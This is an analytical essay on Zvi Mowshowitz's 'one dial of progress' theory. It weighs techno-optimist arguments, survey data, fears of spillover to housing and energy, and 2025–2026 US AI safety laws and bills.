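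One commenter answered Mowshowitz's two-dial thought experiment from the techno-optimist side. The commenter argued that the dial for everything other than AI is mostly a lost cause, because turning it up takes wide agreement, and people who are comfortable but insecure have become terrified of risk. Birth rates are also falling, so fewer workers will have to support more old people. AI could supply the missing labour, and somebody can advance it from a basement without asking anyone, so the commenter thought rules on AI threaten the future more than they protect it. Mowshowitz had guessed that techno-optimists see AI as their last hope, and this commenter openly held that view. The claim about advancing AI from a basement was already doubtful, since the most capable systems need huge data centres.

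### Hanson and the word "extinction"

Mowshowitz had written that Robin Hanson expected human extinction, and Hanson replied in the comments that this was a poor summary of his view. He expected our descendants to change a lot over the long run, and asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we are now so different from them.

Mowshowitz replied that he understood Hanson to expect computer programs to replace us, much sooner than in a million years. He also understood Hanson to expect that these programs would mostly not share our values, and that their values would change according to what helped them compete. He apologised for not checking first and changed his wording to describe replacement "in a way that I would consider human extinction". Hanson still thought "mostly" was too strong, since he expected fewer differences in values than that. He agreed that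 the change would probably be faster than past change, but didn't see what speed had to do with extinction.

Hanson and Mowshowitz disagree a little about a factual question, how much of our values the machines will keep. Their larger disagreement, which no amount of evidence about AI would settle, is about what should count as survival. For Hanson, the line continues however strange it becomes, as long as each generation comes from the one before. Mowshowitz cares whether biological humans, and the things they value, are still around at the end. Speed matters to him because a fast change would happen to people now alive rather than to their distant descendants.

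Hanson shows that a clever person can support setting the dial all the way to Yay Progress without relying on a theory of how public debate works. He says publicly exactly what he expects and why he prefers it to the alternative.

### Other explanations of the dismissive pieces

If Cowen and Andreessen were not acting on the one-dial theory, the arguments Mowshowitz found so poor need another explanation. Motivated reasoning explains some of Andreessen's. He describes an AI tutor as infinitely compassionate, but when the question is whether AI might kill people, he says it is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could reply that software can behave kindly without feeling anything, but by the same reasoning it can be dangerous without intending harm. Motivated reasoning doesn't explain why he wanted this conclusion, though, so another theory has to explain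 that.

Money is an obvious but incomplete explanation for these views. Andreessen says in the essay that his firm is backing as many AI engineers as it can, and a commenter suggested that his public positions help him attract start-ups and the investors who fund him. His proposals would suit such a firm, since they keep regulators away from young companies. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread fear of AI is "probably a Bootlegger", a standard that is damning for him because he has far more at stake than most of them. But other investors with money in technology disagreed with him. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the venture capital firm Point Nine, called his article "riddled with ad hominem arguments". Money also doesn't explain Cowen's column, which has no obvious connection to an investment.

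Another commenter asked how the one-dial theory fits with Andreessen's reported opposition to new housing in his own town. In the 2023 essay he blames inequality partly on government interference in housing, so he almost certainly thought the subject mattered. A disciplined strategist who wanted the dial up everywhere would have kept quiet about plans to build nearby. However, many people sincerely favour building in general but object to it next door, and the theory concerns public argument, where Andreessen has consistently told everyone to build. The episode shows that he doesn't always follow a Yay Progress strategy, but not what he believes about debate.

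On EconTalk, Russ Roberts suggested that the real divide is between control and freedom. This would explain why the same people defend AI, nuclear reactors and free speech online. It also fits the long list of enemies in Andreessen's manifesto, which includes statism, central planning and speech control. It fits Cowen less well, since he opposed Robin Hanson's plan to let volunteers catch Covid, and it doesn't fit Andreessen's own objection to local housing development.

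Roberts also suggested that people choose a group first and take their opinions from it. Cowen assumes in his column that politicians will judge the extinction statement this way, by who signed it. If most people form opinions like this, public debate will behave like a dial even though nobody is trying to turn one. But Roberts's suggestion doesn't easily explain how this quarrel began, because Mowshowitz considered Cowen and Andreessen natural allies, and group loyalty should have kept the three together.

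Mowshowitz also offers a softer version, in which economists and investors are applying sound habits to an unusual case. They have learned that machines create new jobs, that industries capture their regulators, and that predictions of technological doom usually fail. Most of Andreessen's essay consists of these lessons, and he even mocks people who say that this time is different. This explanation is probably the best one, because it covers both men, requires no secret beliefs, and accounts for arguments about AI as well as regulation. But it assumes that AGI is unusual, which techno-optimists dispute. They would say that every generation has thought its own machines were the exception, and that these habits exist to protect people from that mistake.

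### Is there only one dial?

Critics also attacked the theory itself. A commenter on the essay argued that the theory is false of something as broad as progress, and that it sounds like a story people tell to feel clever about the dumb shouting they look down on in others. Another pointed out that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and see no conflict with supporting progress, because they don't count superweapons as progress.

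Andreessen himself makes exceptions in public. He accepts that every platform will have some limits on speech, and says of AI that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use". Nobody took him for an enemy of technology, though he was asking for very little and surrounded the request with thousands of words of enthusiasm.

Mowshowitz had already addressed this when a reader noted that Cowen writes with plenty of nuance about immigration. He thought Cowen was right to do so, because talk that goes too far creates a backlash against immigration and against progress generally. He added that the theory "doesn't allow actual zero nuance". This reply defends the theory but also weakens it, because supporters of progress must then estimate the odds for each narrow measure instead of dismissing them all.

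Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on those odds. Suppose a narrow measure on AI would do 10 units of good if listeners understood it, and 5 units of harm if they heard it as Boo Progress. Asking for it is worthwhile if the chance of being understood is above one in three. If it would do 100 units of good, because it might prevent extinction, a chance of about 5% is enough. If extinction risk is zero and the measure would do no good, asking for it is never worthwhile. So two people can fully agree about how badly public debate works and still disagree about whether to speak, because they disagree about AI. Mowshowitz introduced the theory to explain why the argument about AI was going so badly, but the theory can't replace that argument.

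The other main objection is that, as with exceptions during Covid, the single-dial theory becomes true only if people act on it. If nearly everyone pushes the dial straight up or straight down, listeners adapt as well as speakers, and the rare person who asks for an exception sounds like an opponent in disguise. One commenter advised refusing to act on the single dial and creating more dials.

A believer in the theory can accept all of this and still decline to go first, because the first few people to speak as if the debate already had many dials will be misunderstood and hurt their own cause, even though everyone might be better off in such a debate. Another reader thought the number of dials might depend partly on where people talk, since nuance competes badly when everyone is on a single platform such as Twitter. If so, a careful speaker could start somewhere smaller, where the chance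 of being understood is already high enough.

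## Whether caution about AI spreads to other technologies

Suppose a campaigner is deciding whether to call publicly for a narrow measure on AI. The call is worth making if the chance that it produces the measure, multiplied by the harm the measure would avoid, exceeds the chance of spillover from AI to other fields, multiplied by the progress that would be lost. As an illustration, here are two campaigners with invented numbers, in arbitrary units:

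| | Hopeful campaigner | Gloomy campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the measure | 10% | 2% |
| Harm avoided | 200 | 200 |
| Expected benefit | 20 | 4 |
| Chance of spillover | 10% | 30% |
| Progress lost | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost | 10 | 30 |
| Verdict | Speak | Keep quiet |

The two agree about how dangerous AI is and how much progress is worth, and disagree only about politics. The more pessimistic one should still speak up if the measure would prevent more than 1,500 units of harm, and someone who fears extinction might well expect it to prevent that much.

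Only losses that the campaign causes should count against it. If a town would have fought a data centre anyway because of electricity bills, the loss of that data centre shouldn't count against the people who warned about extinction.

### Do attitudes lie on one line?

Americans have become more concerned about AI and more supportive of nuclear power over roughly the same years, which suggests that they don't have a single attitude to progress. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Support for building more nuclear power plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

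People also distinguish between uses of the same technology. Facial recognition and driverless cars both depend on AI, but when Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021, 46% thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and only 26% thought so of driverless cars. The figure was 30% for gene editing to protect babies from serious disease and 13% for brain chips that improve thinking.

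Percentages like these can't show how closely people's answers about different technologies are correlated. People who are keener than average on driverless cars may also be keener than average on gene editing, even if they like one much more than the other. But a modest correlation would not be enough for the one-dial theory. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, answers about AI would account for only about 9% of the variation in answers about nuclear power. The theory is also about what public debate can convey, and people with many separate opinions might still hear every speech as "more" or "less". The surveys therefore count against a single underlying attitude, but only indirectly against step 2.

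Political parties can also cause people's views on separate issues to line up. Mowshowitz said in 2023 that AI showed almost no partisan split. Pew had found one in 2021, when 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2025 the shares were almost equal, at 50% and 51%. The parties still differed on new nuclear plants, which 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured.

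People across the political spectrum still worried about AI in 2026. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same week, the Republican John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI kill switch, and the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders wanted superintelligence banned (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy and Sanders agree on very little about energy, taxes or business, which suggests that neither treats AI as just another part of a general position on progress.

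Support for AI bills may be starting to divide by party. When Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they had four cosponsors from both parties. By December Trahan had revised the bill, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. If caution about AI becomes a Democratic cause, people will have a better reason than they had in 2023 to assume it comes with a package of other views.

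### Has spillover happened?

The best historical case for spillover is nuclear power. Yglesias (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, blames 1970s activists for rules so heavy that they made reactors uneconomic, and he thinks the same ideas still influence disputes over renewable energy and long-distance power lines. But he also quotes two leaders of that movement, Paul Ehrlich and Amory Lovins, who objected to cheap, abundant energy itself because of what people would do with it. That objection applies to solar farms as well as reactors, so it's no surprise that it spread, whereas the argument that people might lose control of AI gives no reason to block a solar farm.

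Data centres are the most likely place for caution about AI to hinder building in general. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns against them, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Of the politicians who publicly opposed large projects, 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats. The campaigners complained mostly about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space, all of which would apply equally to a data centre not used for AI.

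The opposition also extends to the power grid. In Maryland, landowners have fought the Piedmont Reliability Project, a planned 67-mile transmission line, partly because they believe they would lose farmland to supply data centres in Virginia. A techno-optimist can fairly call this spillover from AI to energy. But the opposition began with AI's use of land and power, and the line would have been just as unpopular if campaigners had never mentioned extinction.

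Sanders's motives are harder to separate. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, largely because of concerns about jobs and the power of billionaires, and by September 2026 he also wanted to ban superintelligence. More than 230 environmental groups had asked Congress for a similar moratorium, mainly because of energy, water and the climate. A moratorium would give people who fear extinction more time, whatever its motive, so they may be tempted to support it. If they do, they will be restricting construction in order to restrict AI, as believers in the one-dial theory expect.

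Demand from AI has made some other technology easier to build. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power from a Three Mile Island reactor that had closed in 2019, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. Congress passed a law the same year to speed up reactor licensing.

California offers a closer test, because the same governor signed laws to make housing easier to build and a law to regulate AI. In June 2025 Gavin Newsom signed a law exempting much new urban housing from environmental review, which opponents had long used to block such projects. On 29 September he signed SB 53, a safety law for the most advanced AI, and less than two weeks later he signed one allowing taller housing near public transport. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's power authority in June 2025 to develop a new nuclear plant, and that December she signed the RAISE Act, also on advanced AI.

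The Trump administration has also tried to loosen permission requirements for nuclear reactors while tightening them for AI models. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. His administration at first dismissed security worries about AI, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before an advanced model's release would in effect formalise what the administration now does.

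These cases show that restrictions on AI don't reliably bring restrictions elsewhere. They can't rule out a small effect, since housing or energy reform might have gone further without the AI laws. But the housing shortage and the demand for electricity influenced those reforms much more obviously than talk of extinction did. In the campaigner's calculation above, a low chance of spillover therefore seems more reasonable than a high one.

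### Can a narrow measure survive politics?

Even without spillover, a campaigner might ask for a narrow measure and get a broad or useless one. The main American measures and proposals so far are these:

| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Frontier AI, plus plans for a public computing cluster |
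| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025 | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Frontier AI |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Publish a safety framework | Frontier AI, plus jobs, education, research and more |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Independent evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Frontier AI |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before release | Frontier AI |
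| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies; safety standards; liability; limits on the pace of development | Frontier AI |

The two state laws are narrow. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters doesn't need permission, and neither does a start-up building on another company's model. The law also promotes technological progress by planning a public computing cluster for researchers and others. Andreessen had feared rules that protect big companies from small ones, but these laws burden the big companies.

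However, the state laws require little. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 mostly makes developers publish and follow plans of a kind that several already had. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks even as governments lost interest in safety. Companies lose little when the law requires what they already do. That partly supports step 4 of the one-dial theory, in which the resulting rules favour insiders and miss the main danger, but not the claim that they do harm in every other field.

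California lawmakers did restrict ordinary AI in the same session, with a law on companion chatbots. They passed it as a separate bill in response to harm to children, including suicides. Californians could support either law without the other, and the safety law remained narrow, though someone who believes in a single dial might see both laws as signs of a general mood against AI.

The first serious attempt in Congress at a federal AI framework was broad. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a 269-page draft in June 2026, also covered the workforce, education, research and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists further additions, including a study of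 content moderation and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. Most of these provisions are unrelated to extinction, and this breadth is the expected result of a narrow request under the one-dial theory.

But on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, the bill's sponsors introduced only the part on frontier oversight, as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) calls seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors probably narrowed the bill because each extra chapter gives someone else a reason to oppose it. Legislators who want to pass a bill have an incentive to keep it small, even if they don't care about nuance in public debate.

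Much of the fight over the June draft was about preemption, a clause that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In effect, the draft offered developers relief from state rules in return for federal ones. Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would displace so many state laws. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed it because of the state laws it would displace. So people worried about AI could publicly support one part of a bill and reject another. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws.

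Those three proposals are still about frontier AI but are much stronger than the state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require permission before release, which would directly lower what Mowshowitz's dial measures. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Step 4 is therefore wrong about at least this provision, which targets the danger that now worries Mowshowitz most, AI systems improving their successors.

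None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor. Anthropic has also circulated a draft to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. So far, the narrow measures that have passed are weak, and the strong ones have yet to face a vote. The gloomy campaigner's 2% may be too low for a law like SB 53 and about right for one like the SAFE AI Act.

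### How the dial became a fallacy

Yglesias wrote his article in October 2023 in response to Andreessen's manifesto. The fallacy in its title is to infer that each new technology must be good because technology has, on balance, been an enormous benefit to humanity. Yglesias had abandoned earlier drafts because he doubted that anyone believed this. His counterexample is fentanyl, which criminals have learned to make and distribute far more efficiently. He is confident that techno-optimists annoyed by drug use in San Francisco would admit, if pressed, that this innovation was bad. On AI, he compares a superintelligence to aliens with advanced technology arriving tomorrow, and says people would be a little excited but also quite scared.

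Yglesias doesn't mention Mowshowitz, but one of his readers commented that Mowshowitz had called this "the dial of progress fallacy". Mowshowitz's essay never uses the word "fallacy", and he half accepts the model. The reader did remember an important part of the essay, that people who argue this way know reality is more complicated but think a simple message will benefit the public most.

Yglesias's argument is correct, but it doesn't refute the one-dial theory, because the theory is about what audiences hear. Someone who believes it can agree that fentanyl is bad and that some technologies need limits. Answering him requires evidence about audiences, such as the surveys and laws above. Yglesias comes closer to Mowshowitz's guess about motives when he suggests that techno-optimists may have polarised themselves into merely saying they believe the fallacy.

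Another reader of the same article used the phrase in the opposite way. Andreessen's position made this reader more inclined to accept theories like the dial of progress, because some people fear that a society that gets used to slowing down will forget how to do science and build things. This version treats the dial as a reasonable worry about habits, which is close to spillover. A third reader thought most techno-optimists hold a more modest view, that governments can't predict which advances will do harm. This reader's example was the internet, where many of the harms people feared never happened and the worst harms came from features everyone had welcomed.

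EconTalk's summary of its interview with Mowshowitz also simplifies the theory. It says the debate about extinction is shallow because people assume they must be either for or against technological progress. That makes the dial sound like a plain mistake and leaves out Mowshowitz's partial agreement. These scattered uses don't amount to much influence, and other writers have reached similar ideas without the phrase. Yglesias returned to the subject in April 2026 in *Technological progress isn't always good*. He accepts that the Luddites, who smashed machines to protect their trades, were wrong, but denies that their mistake establishes a universal law.

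### Adding a second axis

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, replace the single line with a chart. One axis is how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take bottlenecks, the human and organisational limits on how quickly that power has effects. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics in the corner where AI is transformative and bottlenecks hardly matter, because both groups expect capabilities to decide everything. The opposite corner contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

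They think too few people take both AI and bottlenecks seriously, and they want their new research organisation to do so. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will see little of the benefit while clinical trials take years. Their organisation would therefore ask how testing could become faster. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's dangers, so they support both faster progress and more protection. Their position builds on the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even transformative technologies spread only as fast as institutions can adapt.

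The chart explains some disagreements better than the dial does. It separates Cowen, who expects bottlenecks to slow AI down, from Mowshowitz, though both want more progress. However, unlike the dial, it sorts people by what they expect rather than what they want, so it puts an executive racing to build superintelligence in the same corner as a protester trying to stop him. When the two argue in public, a listener will still think one wants more progress and the other wants less.

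In November 2026, such opponents signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a founder of e/acc, a movement to accelerate technology. They also include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who want frontier development stopped. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the mixture accurately, naming Verdon alongside Nobel and Turing prizewinners, so at least one news outlet conveyed a message that didn't fit the usual sides.

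The wording made this easier. It combines a complaint that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, which matters most to people who want more caution, with one that the company lobbied for self-serving regulation, which matters most to people who want fewer rules. People who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go faster can both object to a company that, in their view, uses talk of safety to gain power. They share an opponent, but they haven't agreed on any measure.

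The new statement addresses only one of Cowen's complaints about the 2023 one. Its signatories are far more varied, though they still include no car dealers, but they ask readers to reject Anthropic's conduct without saying what law or action should follow. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, a record.
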